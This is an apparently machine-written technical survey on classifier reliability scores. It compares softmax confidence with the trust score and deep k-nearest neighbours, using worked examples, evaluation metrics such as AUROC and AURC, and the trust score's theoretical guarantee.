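# Nearest-neighbour and training-example reliability scores compared with softmax confidence

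## Softmax confidence and what a second score must add

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Anyone who relies on a classifier has to decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person or a slower system. This requires a score that is high when a prediction is likely to be right and low when it is likely to be wrong. For neural networks, the usual choice is softmax confidence, the largest of the class probabilities that the network outputs. The network already computes this score for every prediction, but the score can also be high when the prediction is wrong, which is called a confident error.

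Another family, example-based scores, rates a prediction using labelled examples, usually from the training data, that resemble the input or shaped the prediction. The main ones are the trust score, which compares the input's distances to the classes; deep k-nearest neighbours, which checks the labels of similar examples at every layer; and influence-based measures, which estimate how far a prediction depends on particular training examples. They all need access to the examples and extra computation, so they are only worth using if they find errors that softmax confidence misses.

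### From class scores to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the class score or logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The prediction is "cat" and the softmax confidence is 0.84.

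This number can reasonably be treated as a confidence because of how networks are trained. The standard training loss penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability, and on average the loss is lowest when the output probabilities equal the true ones. A network that reached that ideal would have a softmax confidence equal to its chance of being right, but real networks don't reach it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and obtained an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this partly to the exponential, which turns small changes in the scores into large changes in the output. In the example above, raising the cat score from 3 to 5 lifts the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98.

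### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated, with average confidence well above accuracy. Ranking concerns only whether wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and outputs 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. Squaring every confidence of a calibrated classifier would spoil its calibration without changing the ranking.

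Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence can be far too high on wrong predictions and still usually be higher on correct ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%, but a random correct prediction had higher confidence than a random wrong one 97% of the time. This happened 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, which are collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

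The most common fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every class score by one number T before the softmax. With two classes, this cannot change how inputs rank by confidence, because the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the gap between the two scores, and a larger gap gives a higher confidence at any temperature. With three or more classes, the order can change. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), an input with scores (−2, −3, −3) has a confidence of 0.576 at T = 1, and one with scores (0, −0.1, −3) has 0.512. At T = 3 the confidences become 0.411 and 0.428, so the order flips. The second input's confidence falls less because its top two scores were already almost equal. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), the same three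 images rank in three different orders at temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3.

Temperature scaling can change the order of predictions, but this seems to matter little in practice. When Rabanser and Papernot applied it to three networks on CIFAR-100, calibration improved but the quality of the ranking hardly changed. To find more errors, a score must rank the predictions differently, which generally requires information beyond the confidence itself.

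### Measuring a ranking

The table lists ten invented predictions, sorted by softmax confidence. Seven are right and three are wrong.

| Rank | Softmax confidence | Prediction | Errors so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | wrong | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 1 | 0.167 |
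| 7 | 0.80 | right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.48 | wrong | 3 | 0.300 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The error at rank 4 has three correct predictions above it, the error at rank 8 has six, and the error at rank 10 has all seven, so 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. A tied pair would count as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

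The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes with the number of predictions a user accepts, starting from the most confident. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the table, accepting the top five gives a coverage of 0.5 and a risk of 0.20. The last column lists the risk at each coverage, and its average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which here is 1.532/10, or 0.153. A lower AURC is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted the curve for a CIFAR-100 network whose error rate was 29% on all inputs and about 6% on the more confident half.

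A raw AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the classifier. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that an AURC of 0.05 can be ideal for one classifier and no better than random for another. On a large test set, 0.05 is close to the best possible AURC for a classifier that errs on 30% of inputs, but a classifier that errs on 5% gets the same value from a random order. Excess AURC, which Geifman and colleagues introduced, removes most of this problem by subtracting the AURC of the ideal order. In the table, the ideal order would put the errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10, for an AURC of (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10, or 0.065. The excess AURC is therefore 0.153 − 0.065, or 0.088.

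AUROC and AURC can disagree. If the three errors move to ranks 3, 9 and 10, the AUROC stays at 16/21 but the AURC rises from 0.153 to 0.174. An error near the top counts in almost every running average, so AURC gives more weight to confident errors than AUROC does. AUROC can also mislead when a method changes the classifier as well as the score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) notes that a method which makes a classifier less accurate may add errors that are easy to spot, and so raise its AUROC.

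### Added value

If 100 predictions all have a softmax confidence of 0.95 and five are wrong, the confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the five errors from the 95 correct predictions. A second score helps here only if it tends to be lower for the errors. Its added value is how much better the two scores together detect errors than softmax confidence alone.

A score's own AUROC is a poor guide to how much it adds to softmax confidence. Suppose a second group of 100 predictions joins the first, all with confidence 0.60 and 40 of them wrong. Softmax confidence then has an AUROC of 0.75 over the 200 predictions. A neighbour-based score that equals 9 throughout the first, more confident group and 4 throughout the second also has an AUROC of 0.75, but it adds nothing to softmax confidence because it ranks the predictions in the same order. A binary score that flags only ten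 predictions, the five errors in the confident group and five correct predictions from the same group, has an AUROC of 0.54 alone, barely above chance. But moving those ten predictions to the bottom of the softmax ranking raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80.

Something close to both situations occurs in real data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared softmax confidence with entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.9233, against 0.9230 for softmax confidence, but the two ordered the predictions almost identically and together reached only 0.9235. A simple distance to the average example of the predicted class scored 0.822 alone, and adding it to the other two through a logistic regression lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The experiment used one network and one of the crudest distances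 available, and the logistic regression may be partly responsible for the drop, since it does not optimise the ranking. Even so, a second score clearly needs to add information about errors, not just differ from softmax confidence.

A second score can add to softmax confidence only if predictions with equal confidence differ in how likely they are to be correct. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients. Sixty per cent of them do have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other. The grouping loss is the error that comes from giving the same score to people whose true risks differ. Under squared error, it is the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same output, and recalibration does not remove it.

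Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the grouping loss by dividing inputs with similar confidence into regions according to the network's internal activations, then comparing accuracy between regions. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, toys or origami. There was little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the kind the networks had trained on. The estimate is a lower bound, so some loss may remain even when it is near zero. The results still suggest that a second score has more room to help on unusual inputs than on typical ones.

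### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can go wrong because the input is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give the example of a network trained on digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and more training data would not settle which it is. A picture of clothing is unfamiliar, so the network has no basis for an answer.

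A softmax confidence of 0.5 can come from strong evidence for two classes or from weak evidence for all of them, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. The scores (3, 1, 0) and (−7, −9, −10) produce the same probabilities, although every class fits far worse in the second set. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* by training networks on digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and then showing them pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output was reliably high for the ambiguous digits, but for clothing it ranged from low to high and varied between networks trained on the same data.

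Distinguishing ambiguous inputs from inputs outside the training distribution matters when the two call for different responses. For a system that reads facial expressions, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes deferring on faces whose expression human annotators dispute and rejecting inputs from outside the training distribution. A threshold on any single score put both kinds of input on the same side, but using two scores separated them.

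However, softmax confidence can help detect inputs unlike the training data. Pearce and colleagues report that it reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99% at this task, called out-of-distribution detection, and that purpose-built methods typically add only 1 to 5 points. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker activations late in the network, which lower the confidence much as a higher temperature would.

Out-of-distribution detection is also a different task from error detection. Jaeger and colleagues object that the usual out-of-distribution tests reward a score for accepting inputs that resemble the training data, even those the classifier gets wrong. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the best score for trading off errors against coverage generally blends both kinds of uncertainty. A score that measures only unfamiliarity can therefore be mediocre at finding errors even if it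 is excellent at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### Judging a prediction by its neighbours

Example-based scores take their extra information from inside the network. Each layer turns the input into a vector of activations, called the input's representation at that layer. The penultimate layer comes just before the class scores, which are weighted sums of its activations. In the CIFAR-10 network that Gogulapati trained, the penultimate representation has 512 numbers. Training tends to pull the representations of same-class inputs together at this layer, so the distance between two representations roughly measures how similar the inputs are for the task. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the trust score, notes that one can also measure distances between the raw inputs or at any other layer.

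The nearest neighbours of an input are the labelled examples closest to it. Suppose a model predicts "cat" and we look up the ten nearest training examples. If all ten are close and labelled "cat", they support the prediction. If all ten are close but split evenly between "cat" and "dog", they suggest that the input is ambiguous. Ten close examples labelled "dog" suggest that the prediction is simply wrong. If even the nearest example is far away, the input is unfamiliar, whatever the labels are. Neighbours therefore provide both labels and distances, whereas softmax confidence is a single number.

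Nearest-neighbour scores rely on a representation that keeps different kinds of input apart. Softmax confidence is computed from the same penultimate activations, so a score based on neighbours found there may largely duplicate it. The network may also map an unfamiliar input into the middle of a training class, which is called feature collapse. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, two older network designs mixed images of clothing with the digits. A residual network trained with a constraint that helps preserve distances between inputs kept them apart.

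## The trust score: comparing distances to the classes

The trust score compares how far an input lies from the predicted class with how far it lies from the nearest other class. Jiang and colleagues designed it to check an already trained classifier. It requires the predicted class and a set of labelled examples but not the classifier's probabilities, so it works for random forests, logistic regression and neural networks alike.

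### Computing the score

The calculation starts with a filter, because a single odd or mislabelled training example could otherwise decide the result. For each training example, the filter finds the smallest radius that takes in k examples of the same class. A large radius means that the example is isolated within its class. The filter drops the fraction α of each class with the largest radii. In a class of 200 cat examples with α = 0.05, it removes the ten most isolated. Jiang and colleagues fixed k at 10 and generally chose α by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the data.

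Write Ĥ_c for the examples of class c that survive the filter, h(x) for the class that the classifier h predicts for input x, and h̃(x) for the nearest of the other classes. The trust score is

$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{d\big(x, \hat H_{\tilde h(x)}\big)}{d\big(x, \hat H_{h(x)}\big)}$$

where d is the distance from x to the closest example in the set.

Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" for a photograph that lies 2.0 from the nearest cat left after filtering and 1.0 from the nearest remaining dog. The trust score is 1.0/2.0, or 0.5, which suggests the prediction is unreliable. Now suppose the training data also contain a dog photograph mislabelled "cat", at a distance of 0.4 from the input. Without the filter, this one bad label would raise the score to 1.0/0.4, or 2.5, and make the prediction look reliable. The filter will probably remove the mislabelled photograph, because it must be at least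 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 from every remaining cat.

A group of bad labels is harder to remove. If ten near-identical dog photographs are labelled "cat", their radii are small because they are close to one another, and the filter keeps all ten. The filter also removes the same fraction of every class whether or not the class contains bad labels, so in a clean dataset it deletes correctly labelled photographs of unusual cats.

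The software company Seldon maintains an open-source implementation with some alternatives. Seldon's *TrustScores* describes one that fits a nearest-neighbour classifier to the whole training set and drops the examples whose labels disagree most with those around them. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.trustscore* warns against using a single neighbour for this, since the estimated class probabilities would then all be 0 or 1. The software can also measure the distance to the k-th nearest example of each class instead of the nearest. With k = 2, the mislabelled photograph alone could not bring the distance to "cat" below 2.0. Seldon cautions against features with very different scales. If one feature is age in years and another is income in dollars, the distances will depend almost entirely on income.

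A score above 1 means that the predicted class is also the nearest class, so a nearest-neighbour rule applied to the filtered examples would make the same prediction. If the score is below 1, the rule would predict a different class. The size of the score shows how clear the rule's choice is. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where Jiang and colleagues published the method, therefore asked how the score's performance relates to the rule's.

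The accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule matters. Suppose a two-class classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 inputs and the rule is wrong on 100, with 20 errors in common. They disagree on 30 + 80 = 110 inputs, which get scores below 1. The classifier is wrong on 30 of those, or 27%, compared with 5% overall, so a score below 1 is informative. But most of these warnings are false alarms, and the 20 shared errors all get scores above 1. If the classifier improves to 10 errors, five of them shared with the rule, the two disagree on 100 inputs and the classifier is wrong on only five of those.

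Dividing one distance by the other also discards their overall size. Distances of 20 and 10 give the same score, 0.5, as distances of 2 and 1. If every cat in the filtered data lies within 3 of every dog, an input 100 from the nearest cat must be between 97 and 103 from the nearest dog. Its score is close to 1 whichever class the classifier predicts, and so is the score of an ordinary photograph halfway between the two classes. Like softmax confidence, the trust score therefore has difficulty telling unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

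### Earlier versions of the ratio

The ratio is older than the name "trust score". Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2002), in *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, used it to measure how strange an example x would be if it had the label y:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} D^{y}_{j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} D^{-y}_{j}}$$

The numerator adds up the distances to the k nearest examples with label y, and the denominator adds up the distances to the k nearest examples with any other label. This ratio is an early nonconformity measure, a number for how badly an input with a proposed label fits the labelled data. With k = 1, the setting that Proedrou and colleagues normally used, it is the reciprocal of the trust score without the filter. The "cat" prediction above has a strangeness of 2 and a trust score of 0.5. According to the documentation for Royal Holloway's *TCMKNearestNeighbours*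 software, the measure comes from a technical report of June 2001.

Proedrou and colleagues used the ratio both to make predictions and to judge them. Their method computes the strangeness of a new input under every possible label and compares it with the strangeness of the training examples under their own labels. The p-value of a label is the share of all examples, including the new one, that are at least as strange. Suppose there are 99 training examples, of which three are at least as strange as the photograph with the label "cat" and 59 are at least as strange as the photograph with the label "dog". The p-values are 4/100 and 60/100. The method predicts "dog" and reports a credibility of 0.60 (the largest p-value) and a confidence of 0.96 (one minus the second largest). Low credibility means that even the best label fits badly, as when a system trained on digits receives a letter.

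On a set of 2,007 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, the method had an error rate of 4.29%, the same as ordinary nearest-neighbour classification. For 94.77% of the digits, it ruled out all labels but one at 99% confidence.

The p-values also put the ratio on a fixed scale, which Jiang and colleagues' trust score lacks. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that users would struggle to tell from a trust score whether to trust a prediction. A prediction at the 90th percentile of trust scores doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right.

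Delany, Cunningham and colleagues (2005) used a similar ratio for spam filtering in *Generating Estimates of Classification Confidence for a Case-Based Spam Filter*. Their filter classifies an email by comparing it with stored ones, and they wanted to identify the spam predictions that a user would never need to check. One of their five neighbour-based measures, the Similarity Ratio, divides the summed similarity to the k nearest emails of the predicted class by the summed similarity to the k nearest emails of the other class. The predicted class is in the numerator because the ratio uses similarities instead of distances. They also edited the collection of stored emails beforehand, which resembles the trust score's filtering step.

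For each of five email collections, Delany and colleagues set the threshold just high enough that no legitimate email counted as confident spam. The Similarity Ratio then marked 84% of the spam predictions as confident in one collection but only 16% in another, and 49.0% on average. This is a strict test, since a single legitimate email with a high ratio raises the threshold for the whole collection. None of the other four measures did well on all five collections. When the researchers counted a prediction as confident if at least one of the five measures passed its threshold, the average rose to 79.1%.

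These figures are optimistic because Delany and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same emails. On two further collections, the combined measure marked 85% of the spam predictions as confident, but ten of these emails were legitimate. The ratio was more useful as one signal among several than alone, although the test did not include softmax confidence.

The main novelties in Jiang and colleagues' work were applying the ratio to any classifier's predictions, filtering each class by density and proving a theorem about the result. Later papers have used the ratio in other settings. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) replaces the distances with proximities, which measure how near two examples are according to a random forest. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses the unfiltered ratio to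 improve prediction sets, which are lists of classes built to contain the correct class with a chosen probability.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem relates the trust score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, h\*, which always predicts the class with the highest true probability given the input. No classifier makes fewer errors on average. The theorem rests on these premises:

- **Sampling.** The training examples are random draws from a fixed distribution. There are finitely many classes, each with a positive probability, and the inputs lie in a bounded region of D-dimensional space.
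- **Shape.** In each class, a fraction 1 − η of the distribution lies on a smooth surface, or manifold, of a lower dimension d. The remaining fraction η is noise spread through the full space. Photographs of one object from every angle are roughly of this kind, since they vary in only a few ways although each has thousands of pixels.
- **Regularity.** The density on the surface is continuous and never falls below some positive value. It changes at a controlled rate around the edge of the class's dense region, and that region is nowhere arbitrarily thin.
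- **Filtering.** The filter removes a larger fraction than the noise, so 0 < η < α < 1. The number of neighbours k grows with the number of examples n, at least as fast as log n but not too fast.
- **Distance.** Being clearly closer to one class's dense region than to another's makes that class more likely. If M_i is the dense region of class i and γ is a fixed margin, then for every input x and every pair of classes

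$$\frac{d(x,M_i)}{d(x,M_j)} < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(y=i\mid x) > P(y=j\mid x)$$

Let ε_n be the largest error in locating any class's dense region from n examples. Every surviving example is then within ε_n of the true region, and every point of the region is within ε_n of a surviving example. For large enough n, the following two statements hold with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once:

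$$\xi(h,x) < 1-\gamma-\frac{\varepsilon_n}{d(x,M_{h(x)})+\varepsilon_n}\left(\frac{d(x,M_{\tilde h(x)})}{d(x,M_{h(x)})}+1\right) \Rightarrow h(x)\neq h^*(x)$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi(h,x)} < 1-\gamma-\frac{\varepsilon_n}{d(x,M_{\tilde h(x)})+\varepsilon_n}\left(\frac{d(x,M_{h(x)})}{d(x,M_{\tilde h(x)})}+1\right) \Rightarrow h(x)=h^*(x)$$

The long terms correct for limited data, and away from the dense regions they vanish as ε_n shrinks. With γ = 0.2 and plenty of data, a score below 0.8 means the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a score above 1.25 means it agrees. The theorem does not cover scores in between.

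The proof relies on each measured distance being off by at most ε_n. If the photograph's measured distances are 2.0 from "cat" and 1.0 from "dog", and ε_n is 0.1, then the true distance is at least 1.9 to the cat region and at most 1.1 to the dog region. The ratio of the dog distance to the cat distance is therefore at most 0.58. This is below 0.8, so by the distance premise "dog" is more likely than "cat", and the prediction "cat" cannot be Bayes-optimal. The argument for agreement works the same way, because a class that is clearly closer than its nearest rival is clearly closer than all the others.

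Jiang and colleagues bound ε_n by a constant times

$$n^{-1/(2d)} + (\log n)^{1/(2\beta)}\, k^{-1/(2\beta)}$$

where β describes how the density changes at the edge of the dense region. The bound depends on d, the dimension of the surface, and not on the possibly much larger D. It can still shrink very slowly. Halving the term n^(−1/(2d)) takes 2^(2d) times as many examples, which is 16 times for d = 2 but about a million times for d = 10.

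A classifier can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. Suppose 55% of the emails with a certain pattern are spam and nothing else in them helps to separate the two kinds. The Bayes-optimal classifier calls them all spam and is wrong 45% of the time. If another classifier does the same, a high trust score would correctly indicate that the two agree, even though nearly half the predictions are wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that their result does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassification. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* adds that agreement helps to identify correct predictions when the Bayes-optimal classifier has a low error rate.

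A low score has a similar limit. In a two-class problem, if a prediction disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the predicted class has a probability of at most one half, so the prediction may be only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The other class is then the better prediction, so if the premises held, a user could switch the label instead of sending the case to a person.

### Testing the distance premise

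Most of the premises ensure that the filtered examples show where each class's dense region is. Only the distance premise connects those regions to the probability of a class. It can fail in simple cases because the probability of a class at x depends on how common the class is and how densely its examples lie around x, and the distance to the class's dense region can be a poor measure of both.

Suppose each input is a single number and two classes are equally common. Class A follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and class B follows one with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. With α = 0.05, A's dense region runs from −0.98 to 0.98 and B's from 2.16 to 17.84. An input at −2 is 1.02 from A's region and 4.16 from B's, so the prediction "A" would get a trust score of about 4.1. But −2 is four standard deviations from A's mean and only three from B's, and class B is about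 four times as likely there. The score is high for the wrong class because B is much more spread out.

Unequal class sizes cause the same problem. Suppose a blood test gives values around 0 for healthy people and around 4 for ill people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and 1% of those tested are ill. A value of 2.6 is inside the dense region of the ill group, which runs from 2.04 to 5.96, and outside that of the healthy group, which ends at 1.96. With enough data, the prediction "healthy" would therefore have a trust score near 0. Ill people are 11 times as likely as healthy people to have a value near 2.6, but healthy people are 99 times as common, so "healthy" is right for about 90% of patients with this value.

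A nearest-neighbour vote handles the blood test better than the trust score does. About nine in ten people with values very close to 2.6 are healthy, and a vote would count them, whereas the trust score measures only the distance to each class. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) proves that a vote among all examples within a fixed radius agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, with high probability, for inputs far enough from the boundary between the classes. The proof requires a small enough radius and enough examples, but no assumption about dense regions. It does not cover inputs near the boundary, where even a good classifier is most likely to err.

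The distance premise is more plausible when classes are about equally common, similarly spread out and well separated. Training tends to separate the classes in the penultimate layer, so that layer is a natural place to compute the trust score. But a score computed there may carry much of the same information as softmax confidence, so it may add least where the theorem is most believable.

### The 2018 experiments

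Jiang and colleagues tested the score by using it to rank the predictions. At each percentile, they removed the predictions ranked below it and plotted the accuracy of the rest, which is one minus the selective risk. To see how well a score finds errors, they reversed the ranking and plotted the error rate among the lowest-scoring predictions. The NeurIPS reviewer questioned the apparent use of test data to set the percentiles. Using test data this way does not affect the comparison of rankings, but anyone who deploys the score has to fix a threshold in advance.

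The main tests used five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data, and a dataset of speech sounds called Phonemes. On each dataset, Jiang and colleagues tested a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. They repeatedly split the data into random halves, using one half as the labelled examples for the trust score and the other for evaluation. They compared the score with the classifier's own confidence, separate networks trained to predict the classifier's errors, and two measures based only on distance.

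The trust score's curves were consistently higher than the other methods'. This is good evidence for small datasets of this kind, but not all of it concerns softmax confidence. A random forest's confidence averages its trees' class probabilities, so beating it does not show that the trust score beats softmax confidence. Jiang and colleagues also did not test whether combining the trust score with the classifier's confidence works better than using either alone.

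One of the distance measures, the 1-nearest-neighbour ratio, helps to explain the improvement. It compares the distances to the closest and second-closest classes without using the classifier's prediction. In the running example, these distances are 1.0 and 2.0, so the ratio is the same whether the classifier predicts "cat" or "dog". The trust score is 0.5 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog". Since the trust score did better, knowing whether the nearest class matches the prediction appears to add useful information to knowing that an input lies between two classes.

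In the May 2018 preprint, Jiang and colleagues trained networks of one design on the MNIST digits with different batch sizes and learning rates, which produced different accuracies. The trust score's advantage over the other methods was largest for the less accurate networks and shrank as accuracy rose. Errors also became harder to find, though correct predictions did not become easier to identify. The shrinking advantage and the greater difficulty of finding errors both fit the arithmetic above, in which a more accurate classifier is right in most of its disagreements with the nearest-neighbour rule.

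In the preprint, Jiang and colleagues also tested Inception-v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They computed the trust score at ten intermediate layers and found that deeper layers, closer to the class scores, generally gave better results. They suggest that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, while judging a prediction requires the more abstract features of later layers.

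The published paper has less favourable results for image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues tested convolutional networks on four image datasets. The networks were about 99% accurate on MNIST, 95% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 94% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-100. The researchers measured distances between the class scores, between the activations of the fully connected layer just before them, and between those activations after principal component analysis had compressed them to 20 numbers.

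On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the trust score gave little or no improvement over softmax confidence. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. High accuracy may explain why the score added little on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-100, where the network misclassified about 30% of the images. The overlap between the activations and the softmax confidence is a more likely reason there. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so its dense regions are harder to locate. Distances between long vectors cause further difficulties. Later comparisons include the trust score on many more networks.

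For these image plots, Jiang and colleagues set α to 0, which turns the filter off. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the plotted scores because it requires α to be greater than the noise fraction η, which is greater than 0. In effect, they tested the 2002 ratio on images with k = 1, inverted and computed inside a neural network.

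## Deep k-nearest neighbours: agreement of labels across layers

The trust score compares distances, usually in a single representation. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed instead counting the labels of nearby training examples at every layer of the network. Their method, DkNN, changes how the network makes predictions without modifying the trained network itself.

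Deep k-nearest neighbours uses every layer on the assumption that a misclassified input starts out close to its true class and some layer moves it towards the wrong one. The labels of its neighbours should then change between the early and late layers. Papernot and McDaniel designed the method partly for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause an error, but it can be applied to any input.

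### Counting disagreements

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every training example through the network and store its representation at each layer, along with its label.
2. Run the new input through the network and find the k training examples with the closest representations at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel compared representations by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. They used an approximate search because the early layers had tens of thousands of activations.
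3. For each candidate class, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training.

The count is the nonconformity of input x with the candidate label j. If Ω_λ is the collection of k labels found at layer λ, and the network has l layers, then

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\big|$$

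Let A be the set of nonconformity scores of the calibration examples, each computed with its true label. The empirical p-value of label j is the share of these scores that are at least as high:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. As in the 2002 method of Proedrou and colleagues, the prediction's credibility is that p-value, and its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value. This confidence is called conformal confidence below, to distinguish it from softmax confidence.

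The calibration examples cannot come from the training set. A training example would be its own nearest neighbour, and training has already fitted the network to its label, so its count would be unusually low. The 2002 method avoids a separate calibration set by treating the new input and the training examples alike, but a neural network would then need retraining for every new input.

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5 and there are 100 calibration examples. A photograph gives these counts:

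| Label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 0.12 |
| dog | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.03 |

All 15 neighbours are cats or dogs, so any other label has a total of 15 and a p-value of at most 0.03. DkNN predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.12 and a conformal confidence of 0.97.

The two numbers differ because they describe different labels. The conformal confidence is high because the runner-up label, "dog", fits worse than 97 of the 100 calibration examples do. The credibility is low because the predicted label, "cat", also fits badly, worse than 88 of them.

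Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give a real case with a larger gap. Their support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, predicted that a handwritten 6 was a 4, with a conformal confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. Every label fitted badly, so ruling out the others did little to support "4". They suggest trusting a prediction if its conformal confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, say at least 5%, a test the photograph of the cat would pass.

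At the third layer of the example, three of the five neighbours are dogs. The network's softmax prediction depends on the late layers, so it may well be "dog" when DkNN predicts "cat". The credibility of 0.12 is then for a label the network didn't predict. To check the network's own prediction, a user would need the p-value of "dog", which is 0.03.

Adding up the disagreements across layers also hides their order. If the number of neighbours that disagree with the label "cat" falls from 3 to 2 to 1 through the layers, the total is the same as if it rises from 1 to 2 to 3, although the neighbours are moving towards "cat" only in the first case. The sum also gives every layer equal weight. Papernot and McDaniel found that the 75 nearest neighbours of an ordinary image have more varied labels in early layers than in late ones, so much of a total can come from layers where disagreement is normal.

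Converting the totals to p-values cannot improve the ranking of predictions. A higher total never gives a higher p-value, so credibility ranks inputs in the same order as the smallest total, apart from ties. If 60 of the 100 calibration examples have a total of 0, a single disagreeing neighbour lowers a new input's credibility from 1 to 0.40 or less. But inputs with no disagreeing neighbours all tie at a credibility of 1, so the score cannot separate errors among them from correct predictions.

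### What the conformal guarantee covers

The p-values come from conformal prediction, which assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. With 100 calibration examples and no ties, the new input's score under its true label is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the five highest is 5/101. More generally, the probability that the true label's p-value is at most ε is no greater than ε.

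Strictly, the guarantee requires the p-value to also count the new input, which Papernot and McDaniel's formula leaves out. Including it would change the p-value of "cat" from 12/100 to 13/101, or about 0.129. The difference is negligible with the 750 or more calibration examples they used.

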